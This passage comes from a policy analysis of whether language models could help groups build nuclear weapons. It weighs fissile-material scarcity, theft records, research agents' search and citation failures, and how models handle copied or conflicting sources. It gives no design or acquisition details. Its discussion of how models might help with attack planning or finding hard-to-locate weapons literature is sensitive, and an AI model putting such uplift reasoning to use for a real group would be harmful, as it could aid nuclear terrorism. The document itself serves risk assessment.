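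A tool that only found documents faster would therefore have saved them some of the early months. To save them much of 1966, it would have had to identify which calculations mattered and explain what the results meant.

The three person-years also exclude the team's earlier training. Dobson had spent five years between his first degree and his doctorate, and Pipkorn and Selden had spent six years each, for a total of 17. A language model could save a team like theirs at most the three person-years spent on the project, but a novice would also need it to make up for much of the 17 years of training.

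## The argument that fissile material is the barrier

The organisers at Livermore told their three physicists to assume they already had fissile material. Many people who expect little from language models think this assumption removes the hardest part of the problem, since a chatbot cannot supply the material.

Matthew Bunn, who built a mathematical model to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that highly enriched uranium and plutonium don't exist in nature and that making them is well beyond any plausible terrorist group (openparliament.ca reproduces his testimony). The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute in Washington, considered four routes to a terrorist bomb and judged that making the material was the hardest and least likely. A group that can't make the material would have to steal it, buy it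 or be given it, and governments keep most of it behind armed guards and fortified barriers.

The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Someone who relies on it can concede that a future model will explain the whole open literature without error, and still conclude that a group with no uranium or plutonium can't make a bomb. Anyone who dismisses the danger because models make mistakes in physics, by contrast, has to reconsider whenever a better model comes out. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts the nuclear field with biology and computer security, which lack the same physical barriers. For example, a biologist can grow a large culture from a small sample, which isn't possible with plutonium.

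### Two documents from one set of workshops

The Forum's January 2026 update and Case Lackner and Kara's December 2025 report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation both treat fissile material as the main bottleneck. Both draw on the same closed workshops, which the Forum funded. Case Lackner and Kara describe two virtual meetings, in July and October, and several consultations, and the Forum also mentions in-person workshops. Neither document names the experts or gives the number who held a particular view, so readers can't tell how many dissented when the text mentions only "some experts".

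The Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the capabilities of models. A bottleneck at those sites suits the Forum's members, who build AI models, because it makes the problem largely someone else's responsibility. Case Lackner and Kara, who present their findings as independent, also expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community. One of their reasons is that anyone can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model, so nuclear sites have to be secure against people who do. That reason holds whatever the funder's interests are.

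A more basic weakness is that the workshops left out weapon design, so they never tested the claim that fissile material is the bottleneck. The Forum assumes this claim in its advice about facilities, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Case Lackner and Kara cite only *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* by Wier and Bunn (2006) for their statement that a group might build a crude device from public information.

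### What the Manhattan Project spent on material

The wartime accounts are the best-known support for the argument. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the project's costs up to the end of 1945:

| Item | Millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (producing plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
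| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

People quote different shares for fissile material depending on what they count. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) says that about 80 percent of the project's spending went on the plants that produced it. Bunn told the Canadian committee that material took more than 90 percent of the work and money. Adding the heavy water plants and the special operating materials, which were mostly uranium, to Wellerstein's figure gives roughly the same share of the money.

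Enrichment was expensive because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is chemically almost identical to it. Oak Ridge pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* To produce plutonium, Hanford needed large reactors, plants to make their fuel, and plants to separate the plutonium. By Wellerstein's figures, construction and other one-off costs made up nearly three-quarters of the project's budget and 87 percent of Hanford's. The project therefore had to pay for most of its production system before it could make one bomb.

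Wellerstein explains Germany's failure to build a bomb in similar terms. German physicists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to having an industrial programme. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

These accounts are strong evidence about a government that starts with nothing, but much weaker evidence about a group that steals its material, because thieves don't pay to produce it. Cost is also a poor measure of difficulty. Los Alamos was cheap partly because it didn't need enormous factories, so its 4 percent share of the budget doesn't mean that design was 4 percent of the problem. Haste also raised the cost of production, because the project paid for several methods at once and for heavy water that it kept mainly as a back-up.

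The accounts also don't separate material from knowledge as neatly as they seem to, because part of the barrier to making material has always been a lack of knowledge. Wellerstein writes that the government could release the physics because physicists around the world already knew much of it. The official history left out what he calls the really hard part, which was the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the production plants.

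### Whether a production plant can stay hidden

A large plant is hard to conceal because it needs a site, a workforce, specialised equipment and power. Wartime Oak Ridge is the extreme case. Records cited in a reader comment under Wellerstein's article put its electricity use at about 0.9 percent of national generation, which is a huge amount for one project. The comment was correcting an exaggerated claim, repeated by another reader, that Oak Ridge had used a seventh of all American electricity.

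Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, call getting enough material the most significant technological barrier to a weapon, but add that newer enrichment technology needs less money and energy and is easier to hide. A secret weapons programme also needs far less enrichment than a civilian power programme, so its plant could be smaller.

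Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit organisation, in a study paid for by private donors. Several of the specialists worried that AI and advanced manufacturing together could make secret enrichment easier, for example by helping researchers to recognise dead ends. The specialists also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a weapons programme. Their informed opinions don't show that any model has helped anyone, and the study presents them as a range of views rather than a consensus. It examined the combined effect of many new technologies and deliberately set aside the question of whether AI gives low-capability groups new abilities. The worry about enrichment also applies mainly to governments, since even a small enrichment plant is a major industrial project.

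### How much material exists, and who can check on it

The world has a great deal of fissile material, though people often describe it as scarce. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that there were about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The international convention on physical protection puts amounts as small as a few kilograms in its strictest security category. The barrier for a group without material is therefore the security around these stocks.

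A few governments control most of the world's fissile material. Russia and the United States have about 126 of the 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. The United Kingdom stores another 140.9 tonnes of civilian plutonium, a quarter of the world total, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). This concentration makes the material easier to protect, although it isn't evidence of how well any particular building is guarded.

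Outsiders can check only a small part of the total. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and its European counterpart Euratom apply *safeguards*, which are accounts and inspections intended to detect a government diverting material to weapons. By the Panel's figures, international safeguards or monitoring cover 165 tonnes of the plutonium, or 29 percent, and about 8 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium, or less than 1 percent. Safeguards do not provide physical security, so material outside them may still be very well protected. But the claim that theft is nearly impossible rests largely on assurances from the governments that hold the material.

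The barrier also changes with government policy. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and made the plutonium available to industry. That October Russia formally left an agreement with the United States to dispose of plutonium from both countries' weapons programmes. India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material for military use. These decisions affect how much material needs guarding and where it is, regardless of developments in AI, though they don't make a theft likely.

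### The record of thefts and seizures

Known thefts of weapons-usable material are rare. The IAEA's database lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, according to *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Physics Today, 2026). The agency considers 359 of them, about 11 a year, probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, which includes uranium and plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

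Nuclear Engineering International counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the same database. The IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4 percent of reported thefts. Many thieves seem to want a device for its scrap value and may not care that it contains a radioactive source.

The latest annual total is probably not cause for alarm. *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) gives 236 incidents for 2025, compared with 147 for 2024, and the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting. Of the 2024 incidents, only three were likely to be related to trafficking or malicious use, and the intent behind another 21 was unclear (IAEA, 2025).

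All this is consistent with a very small chance of obtaining material, but it doesn't prove that the chance is small. The database contains what governments noticed and chose to report, and the 236 incidents for 2025 came from only 34 of the 145 participating states. Every seizure is a smuggling attempt that failed, and the IAEA doesn't know how many sales succeeded. Three decades without a seizure of kilograms could mean that nobody stole that much or that the thieves weren't caught.

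The IAEA describes most trafficking as opportunistic, with little planning or technical skill, and some sellers offer material that isn't radioactive. This is only mildly reassuring, because competent smugglers are the least likely to end up in the database. The agency has also seen a few cases in the past decade that appeared better organised and resourced.

### Once a group has the material

Wier and Bunn's article does not clearly support the view that knowledge is unimportant. They concluded that a nuclear attack might be among the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt. But if a highly capable group obtained enough material, they saw "few grounds for confidence" that the group would be unable to use it. They were warning against ruling out success, which is compatible with frequent failure, as Bunn's own figure of 40 percent for this stage implies.

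Bunn told the Canadian committee that government studies in the United States and several other countries had found it plausible that terrorists could build a crude, unsafe weapon. The group would have to be well organised and stay focused on the project for a long time. It would also need some knowledge of physics, other specialised technical knowledge and the ability to machine material. A language model might help with the physics, but it can't keep a group organised or machine material. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay, argued that two well-known studies had greatly exaggerated the threat of terrorists building a bomb from acquired material, though it still saw no room for complacency.

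If a group already has fissile material, m no longer limits the absolute uplift. With the worked example's invented values, doubling k raises the group's chance of success by 9 percentage points, 100 times the increase when m is 0.01.

Speed also matters. A government that discovers a theft of fissile material will search for the thieves and the material, and every month the thieves spend correcting their design gives the police more time to find them. A model that shortened this work could therefore raise the thieves' chance of success, even if they would eventually have found the same answers in a library.

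The Forum describes a principle of nuclear security that counts against relying on the scarcity of material alone. Under *defence in depth*, a site has several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure lets an attacker succeed. The difficulty of designing and building a device is a further layer, outside the site. If language models reduce that difficulty, security depends more on guarding the material. A sceptic can reply that public information had already reduced it so much that models can add little, but that reply depends on the evidence about k, not on the scarcity of material.

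### Governments that already hold material

The material barrier is weakest for states that already have fissile material. States without nuclear weapons own about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, and 44.4 tonnes of that belongs to Japan, so a shortage of plutonium is not what keeps Japan from having a bomb. Almost half of Japan's share is stored in the United Kingdom, so Japan does not have immediate access to all of it. All of this plutonium is under international safeguards, and owning it does not mean a state intends to build weapons.

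Iran is a more pressing case because inspectors no longer have complete information. The IAEA (2026) reports that its Director General requested a special report on Iran's enriched uranium, including its highly enriched uranium. In a later report, the IAEA (2026) says that in November 2025 Iran declared an agreement reached in Cairo terminated, and that in January 2026 the agency wrote again about declarations Iran had not provided. A government in this position might gain little from a language model, but only because it already has scientists and knowledge.

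### Whether models could weaken the barrier itself

The experts who call material the bottleneck also worry that models could help someone obtain it. Security at nuclear sites depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. The Forum thinks publishing information about civilian facilities may have been less risky when people had to request documents and work through them by hand. It also lists planning attacks and deceiving staff as possible concerns. Case Lackner and Kara expect models to make familiar kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones, and note that an attacker would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk facilities.

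Nobody has shown how large this effect is. The nearest evidence is the Amazon smuggling trial, which found that language models had no measurable advantage over a search engine but compared only written plans. Developers would find it hard to test much more than that by themselves, because governments and operators keep realistic details of threats and security measures secret. The Forum adds that much of the relevant knowledge would apply equally to other critical infrastructure, which makes it hard for a developer to decide what to restrict.

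An effect on security changes the argument even if no one has measured it. The material barrier made the quality of the models irrelevant only to help with design. If models can also help people get material, the strength of that barrier depends partly on what the models can do, and a judgement that experts reached in 2025 may not hold for later models. Case Lackner and Kara acknowledge this when they write that new capabilities may bring new risks.

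### A small risk that models could still increase

If a group has no fissile material and little prospect of getting any, the argument shows that the absolute risk is small and that teaching the group physics can't make it large. But a model's uplift isn't necessarily zero, because scarce material doesn't limit the relative increase in that risk.

Even if fissile material is the bottleneck, protecting it isn't necessarily the best use of resources. Because the chance of success is a product, halving either k or m halves it, however small m already is. Better security at nuclear sites should come before restrictions on models if it achieves a larger proportional reduction for the same money and effort. The Forum leans towards site security but gives no estimate of what either measure would cost or achieve.

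## Finding and combining scattered sources

The claim that the physics is public assumes people can find and understand the relevant documents. The physicists at Livermore could do both, though even they struggled to work out what to ask. People with less training may fail at either step.

### What stands between a document and its reader

The International Nuclear Information System (INIS) gives an idea of the volume of open nuclear literature. The IAEA founded this archive in 1970 to spread information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to the IAEA's *INIS FAQs*, it had more than 4.8 million records and over 634,000 full texts by 2024, and anyone can search it without registering. At ten minutes per full text, one person would need more than fifty years of full-time work to read them all. Contributors add well over 100,000 items a year, according to the IAEA's *Major Nuclear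 Repository Adopts New Fully Searchable Digital Platform*.

Most of INIS would be useless to someone designing a bomb, and the few relevant items are hard to find among millions of others. An ordinary web search may also miss them. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, cites a Google Scholar estimate that more than a third of the documents in INIS appear nowhere else.

A searcher also has to know what to look for. INIS uses a thesaurus of more than 31,000 terms, and a newcomer who doesn't know the specialist word for a subject may never find the documents about it. The IAEA has eased this problem with a search that covers the text of documents as well as their catalogue entries. People can search in eight languages and read titles and abstracts in English, but the documents themselves stay in their original languages. Someone who finds the right paper may still be unable to follow its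 mathematics, because specialists tend to skip steps they find obvious.

Experts may use one term for different things. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) give an example from meteorology, where "Spanish plume" can mean a stream of dry air, the wider weather pattern around it, or both. A reader who doesn't know this will think papers contradict each other when they only define the term differently.

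A model can translate a document or explain its notation once the user has it, but finding the document takes a search.

### How a research agent works and where it fails

A *research agent* is a language model that runs its own searches. It divides the user's question into smaller ones and sends a query about one of them to a search engine, which returns page titles, addresses and short excerpts. The model opens one of these pages. After each step, it searches again, opens another page or stops. Once it stops, it extracts what it needs, compares the sources and writes a report with citations.

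Mistakes can begin when an agent divides the question into parts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, classified the failures in agents' reports and found that about 11 percent were misunderstandings of the request and another 6 percent came from sticking to a plan that no longer suited the results. Novices are especially exposed to such failures because their original question may be poor and they won't notice when the agent makes it worse.

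*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines step-by-step records of how two models searched and read to answer 100 difficult web research questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, made ineffective queries in 41 of its attempts, and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, did so in 47. In about a fifth of the attempts, the models relied on the search engine's excerpts when they should have opened the page. In 12 attempts, MiroThinker overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give up, and on another set of 100 questions it stopped too early on 75.

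Agents are much better at copying text than at judging its importance. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three agents the same 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each. Every quotation from two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, was word for word. All three agents also recognised the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, but they wrongly put 40 to 79 percent of the other articles, which mentioned it only in passing, in the same group.

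Agent systems have the most trouble comparing sources and writing the report. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two systems. One made unsupported claims in 80 of its reports, and in 23 it neglected conflicting evidence or relied too heavily on some sources. The other made unsupported claims in 25 and strayed from the user's request in 51. These counts are uncertain because a language model, GPT-5, graded the reports, and the second system also ran on GPT-5. The models tested are also small or about a year old, so the types of failure are more informative than the rates.

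Comparing sources can mislead even when every source is real. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting several papers as independent evidence when they analyse the same data. Popular accounts of nuclear weapons pose a similar problem, since ten websites may all have copied one book. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and someone who has found them still has to check their accuracy separately.

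Dividing the work among several agents creates more chances for error, because each passes on a summary of what it read. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. In one system they studied, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports originated with the agent that coordinated the others. About 31 percent of those were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes.

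### How much of a literature the tools find

A human team had searched for every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102. This let Al Kalbani and colleagues count the sources that five AI tools missed when they searched for the same articles in the summer of 2026. The best tool found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57.

Much of the shortfall came from a lack of access. When the researchers signed in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Some websites had blocked the agents, and one publisher offered older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't match. Without library logins, the five tools together found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019. Much of the open literature on nuclear weapons predates 1995, so agents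 may do worse there, but there is no known comparable test on that literature.

Other tests give lower figures. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent recovered 21 percent of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys, and three newer agents recovered at most 25 percent in a retest. They improved mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise. *ScholarStack* (2026) reports that its specialised research system recovered 18 percent of the references in expert surveys, compared with 5 percent for Claude Code. The system in *AutoSynthesis* (2026) had the much narrower task of statistically summarising studies on one question, and it found five of the seven studies that human researchers had used.

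However, human reference lists are an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model rated only 51 percent of human-cited papers at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of papers in the best automated selections. A model may favour papers chosen by other models, but people also disagree about what to include.

A review that misses half the literature has failed, but a designer with a practical problem may need only one good source for each question. Before anyone signed in to a library, the five tools had found three of the four articles that the human team considered essential. Low recall is therefore weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears, although it matters more if the missing document is the one that corrects the others.

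### Accuracy and time saved

Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which at most 52 percent of model-generated references matched a real article. In their own scored searches and syntheses, every article the tools named existed. One search they excluded, because the tool had used the human team's published data, did include an invented article.

A more persistent problem is that models cite real sources that don't support their claims. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different ingredients. The highest citation accuracy Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured was 66 percent, for a 2025 system from OpenAI. An expert can catch such errors by checking the source, but a novice may not understand it well enough to notice them.

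Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked three tools to write a synthesis of all 102 articles, and two experts scored the results without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts considered the syntheses largely accurate and gave them lower marks for insight. They disagreed about quality. One gave Claude Code's version an average of 4.3 out of 5, and the other gave it 2.8. One synthesis included a claim of "absolute consensus" on a point, although the researchers had told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

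The clearest figures on time come from *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), in which two junior researchers reviewed the same economic question in early 2024, one with AI tools and one without. The researcher with AI took 90.5 hours, 23 percent less than the other's 117.75. Analysing the papers took less than half as long with AI, but revising the report took 27 hours instead of about 18 because the first draft was weaker. The finished reviews were similar in quality, though they shared only four references. With only one person using each method, the difference in time could easily reflect the researchers rather than the tools.

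Avis et al. (2026) tried three kinds of AI tool on nineteen pieces of policy research and found the tools promising early in a project but of limited use for complex questions with several parts.

### Earlier judgements about weapons

Stewart's 2024 framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons sets out five ways in which a model might help someone produce them.

| Kind of help | Stewart's judgement in 2024 |
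|---|---|
| Brainstorming a production process | Adds little to books and the web; restrictions would usually be disproportionate |
| Technical assistance with a particular problem | Already possible from text logs, with images and video likely to follow; may breach export controls |
| Writing code to evaluate designs or simulate steps | One of the key areas where models could help |
| Designing parts | Beyond the models of the time; an urgent matter if that changed |
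| Sending parts for manufacture | Not yet possible; developers should prevent it for weapons |

Stewart treated technical assistance as more serious than brainstorming by pointing out that governments already control such assistance through export law, though he didn't explicitly rank the two.

Research agents make it harder to separate brainstorming from technical assistance. A general list of steps is brainstorming, but an agent can also search hundreds of documents for the answer to one specific problem, which is closer to technical assistance even if every document is public. Stewart expected something like this when he listed the models' lack of specialist knowledge as a safeguard that might disappear once they could draw on specialist documents when answering.

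OpenAI had reported a test of research speed a year earlier, in 2023. Its testers put questions about the same four types of weapon to GPT-4, then its newest model, and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts could understand. It did not report the number of questions or a separate result for nuclear weapons. The testers also found that many of GPT-4's answers were vague or wrong, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors.

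Long answers are now more dependable, at least when the model is given the sources. The two experts judged syntheses of about 3,600 to 7,500 words to be largely accurate. Current agents also retrieve and cite documents, so a user can check the answer. But Amazon's smuggling trial found no measurable advantage, which suggests that faster research doesn't necessarily lead to better plans.

### Does saving time count as uplift?

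A faster search can help someone succeed who would otherwise have given up, but it doesn't change k, the chance of reaching an adequate design, for someone who would have finished the research anyway.

Suppose a hundred people begin a piece of research that takes 118 hours without AI and 90 with it, roughly the times that Egan and colleagues recorded. The other numbers are invented. Sixty people would give up before 90 hours, ten would give up between 90 and 118, and thirty would continue until they finished. Thirty people finish without AI and forty finish with it, a relative uplift of 1.33. If twenty people would give up before 90 hours and fifty between 90 and 118, the same 28-hour saving would raise the number who finish from thirty to eighty.

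An average time saving can't show how much uplift a model provides unless we also know when people would have given up. The study by Egan and colleagues couldn't measure this because both researchers were employees with time set aside for the task. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 test doesn't mention anyone giving up. To measure it, a test would have to let participants quit or give them a deadline that some would miss.

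Helping someone who would otherwise abandon a search after a hundred hours to finish their reading probably hardly changes P, the overall chance of success, if they work alone, because such a person is unlikely to obtain material or build a device. The help could matter more to a group, which might have a capable machinist and a source of material but nobody willing or able to read technical papers.

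Saved time can help people who would have finished anyway, as well as thieves trying to stay ahead of the police. A group with a fixed budget, for example, can spend the extra hours checking its work.

Time saved is a poor measure of how much a model helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. Such a person might search for a year without finding the right term. A model that supplied it in a minute would have done more than save them a year, because they might never have found it on their own.

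## Telling sound claims from wrong ones

Someone who has gathered the relevant documents still has to decide which to believe. This is unusually hard with nuclear weapons because the people best able to correct published mistakes may not do so.

### Why mistakes stay in print

Physicists can point out a colleague's wrong result on an ordinary subject, but the US government's silence about nuclear secrets extends to individual experts. Under *Title 10* of the eCFR, the online federal regulations, people with access to secret weapon data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of anything in the open literature that is, or might be, Restricted Data.

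The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin for employees and contractors, defines a comment as any activity that would help an outsider locate classified information or confirm that it is accurate. Employees may own a book that contains classified information, but they must not mark the accurate passages. The bulletin also warns them not to say "no comment" only about true claims, because that would reveal which claims are true. Violations can lead to administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

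Officials therefore stay silent about true and false claims alike, and authors who want to fill a gap have to guess. Their guesses can look very precise. Wellerstein, the historian who questioned the Livermore result, tracked down a draftsman who had drawn diagrams for a book on nuclear weapons. According to *Visualizing fissile materials* (2014), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, one drawing was originally four feet long, and shrinking it to fit the page made it look packed with fine detail. The draftsman told him that the diagrams "advertise an accuracy they do not have", but an author who copies one may never learn of these doubts.

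Government reviewers also remove secret passages from documents before releasing them, as they did with the Livermore records. Readers guess at the missing words, and the official text around a gap can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

Some errors may be deliberate. A government could plant false details to waste a rival's time, and its silence would leave them uncorrected, just as it does honest mistakes. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether or how often this has happened.

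### Hoaxes that fooled buyers and reporters

Swindlers have also invented nuclear materials. Red mercury supposedly came from a secret Soviet laboratory and, in some versions of the story, made tiny nuclear bombs possible. According to The Moscow Times' *Red Mercury*, it sold for as much as $350,000 a kilogram, and the trade led to criminal investigations in four countries and a dozen arrests. Many organisations, including a Swedish trading company, tried to find out whether the name was a hoax or a code word for real nuclear material.

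The Department of Energy called red mercury a "half baked scam" in a 1992 newsletter, quoted in the magazine Soldier of Fortune and in *Red Mercury* on Peter Hounam's website. The department could probably speak plainly because it had no secret to give away. But a public correction doesn't help buyers who haven't read it or don't believe it, and International Business Times UK reported that Islamic State set out to buy the substance some two decades later.

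Reporters made a similar mistake in November 2001, after the Taliban fled Kabul. A correspondent for the Times of London found papers in an abandoned house that seemed to describe a thermonuclear device. The BBC showed the document, and CNN and the Associated Press picked up the story (HeraldNet, *Terrorists, journalists stumble over A-bomb 'recipe'*, 2001). A website then pointed out that at least part of the text matched, word for word, a 1979 parody from a science humour magazine (The Village Voice, *Al Qaeda Duped*). The editor of the magazine's successor said that whoever printed it probably had either poor English or a sense of humour (Times Higher Education, *Osama's bin'ad*, 2001). All four news organisations relied on the same papers, and the Times and the BBC used the same reporter.

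The claim that the parody duped al-Qaeda was probably overstated. *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program* (Albright, 2002) describes what seems to be the same document. A reader had drawn arrows from the names of three invented chemical elements to a note in Arabic dismissing them as nonsense. Albright, a physicist who reviewed many of the seized papers, concluded that the group's readers were somewhat discerning.

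Other papers were harder to judge. One Arabic document of more than 25 handwritten pages had some relatively sophisticated sections and others that Albright called "remarkably inaccurate or naive". It also left out many critical steps. CNN found student notes in Kabul with drawings that appeared to come from this document, so a teacher may have passed its mistakes on to a class.

Al-Qaeda also encountered scams in at least two of its attempts to buy highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden reportedly told two visiting Pakistani nuclear scientists that he had some radiological material, or could get it, and they replied that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it. A language model might now give the same kind of warning to people without access to nuclear scientists. That could raise m, the chance of obtaining material, as well as k, the chance of an adequate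 design, because a group that avoids a scam still has its money for a real seller. Albright expected that al-Qaeda would eventually have acquired nuclear weapons, despite its bad documents, if it had remained in Afghanistan.

### Why ten copies are not ten confirmations

A reader who can't check a claim directly may judge it by how often it appears. This works badly when authors copy one another.

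Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and that an author who investigates it independently will state it 60 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent of the time if it is false. Each such author who states the claim doubles the odds that it is true. If ten authors investigate separately and all state it, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If one investigates and nine copy without checking, the odds are only 2 to 1, because the copies add no evidence.

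Copying adds some evidence if the copyists read critically. Suppose each of the nine would repeat a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 80 percent of the time. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9/8, and all nine together multiply them by about 2.9.

| Origin of the ten texts | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate investigations | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
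| One investigation, nine critical copyists | 5.8 to 1 | 85% |
| One investigation, nine uncritical copyists | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The reader sees ten texts in every case. Identical wording or a shared citation may reveal the copying, but a good paraphrase hides it.

### What a model can do with a disputed claim

A language model can check claims in several ways without access to secrets. It can compare sources for signs that they share an origin. It can also test a claim against textbook physics, rejecting, for example, a formula whose units don't match. If it can run programs, it can do a calculation to see whether a number is plausible.

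A claim can be consistent with all the public physics and still be wrong, especially if it depends on how materials behave in a nuclear explosion, since that information is often secret. A calculation also must be checked against real measurements before anyone can trust it.

A model may repeat what its sources say most often, because during training it has more chances to learn to predict claims that appear in many texts. Developers commonly remove exact duplicates from training data, but paraphrased copies are harder to catch.

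Mistakes that come from copying do more damage than the same number of random ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project fails if it gets any of five disputed points wrong. A person who has a 60 percent chance of being right on each point, independently, gets all five right about 8 percent of the time. If a model raises that chance to 80 percent, the person gets all five right about 33 percent of the time, about four times as often.

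Now suppose the model is always right on four of the points and always wrong on the fifth, because all its sources copied one mistake. Its accuracy is still 80 percent, but anyone who relies on it for all five points will fail every time. An average test score would not distinguish this model from the helpful one. In practice, a user might discover the mistake through an experiment or a calculation, but only after some delay.

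### How models weigh conflicting documents

Experiments on harmless subjects suggest that repetition influences models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models small tables, each labeled with its source, that disagreed on facts such as a person's political affiliation. In some trials, a government source conflicted with a single social media source whose table was repeated. The repetition swayed the models although it added no information. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect, but they still didn't consistently follow their original ranking of the sources.

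Larger models may be better at discounting paraphrased copies. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compares the influence of paraphrased documents with that of distinct ones. When the evidence was already in conflict, further paraphrases soon lost their influence on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, while distinct documents kept more of theirs. In some scenarios, smaller models gave more weight to the paraphrases. Models were also less likely to abandon an initial belief if the evidence for it came first.

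A language model can leave out a correct answer because fewer documents support it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested 200 examples with two correct answers each. One document supported the first answer, and between one and three supported the second. As the imbalance grew, two standard methods performed worse, by up to 8 percent in one case, because the model more often left out the answer with less support. A model could likewise leave out a correction that a designer needs if only one document contains it and the others repeat the error.

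*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that taking a vote among the retrieved passages fails whenever misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. Telling a model to filter out misleading passages works only if it can recognise them. The paper's remedy was to supply background information about the media outlets. That would help less with nuclear weapons, where a truck driver's self-published book may be more accurate than one from a respected publisher, and officials won't say which is right.

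### Retracted papers and stated confidence

Journals sometimes retract a paper, withdrawing it publicly after finding a serious problem. Retractions make a convenient test because the official verdict is published. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. He gave their titles and abstracts to three open-weight models without web access and asked whether each paper had been retracted. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data.

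OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. Even when a model was right, its detailed reasons were usually wrong. The models rarely mistook papers in good standing for retracted ones, giving 28 false reports of a retraction and 48,803 correct answers.

A model with a search tool could have looked up the retraction notices, so these figures understate what current systems can do in ordinary science. Searching helps much less with a mistake about nuclear weapons, because there may be no official notice to find.

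Asking a second model would not have helped much either. All three models missed the same 125 papers, but if their mistakes had been independent, they would have had only about 98 misses in common. Thelwall thinks it reasonable to assume that their training data overlapped. Agreement among several models, like agreement among several websites, may therefore come from a single source.

A novice could cope with an unreliable model if its stated confidence were *calibrated*, so that about 80 percent of the claims it called 80 percent likely were true. Thelwall didn't ask for probabilities, but in one follow-up test he gave the models the full texts of published papers, asked whether they contained clear errors of method, and told the models to leave out any error they were unsure about. The models reported clear errors in between 58 and almost 100 percent of the papers for which they gave a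 usable answer, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall looked at 30 papers and found only two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure. The other reports he checked were wrong or concerned minor slips.

A model's warnings contain almost no information if it flags nearly every paper. If 10 papers in 100 have a serious flaw, and the model flags all 10 and 90 percent of the sound ones, it flags 91 papers. Only 11 percent of those are flawed, compared with 10 percent of the whole set.

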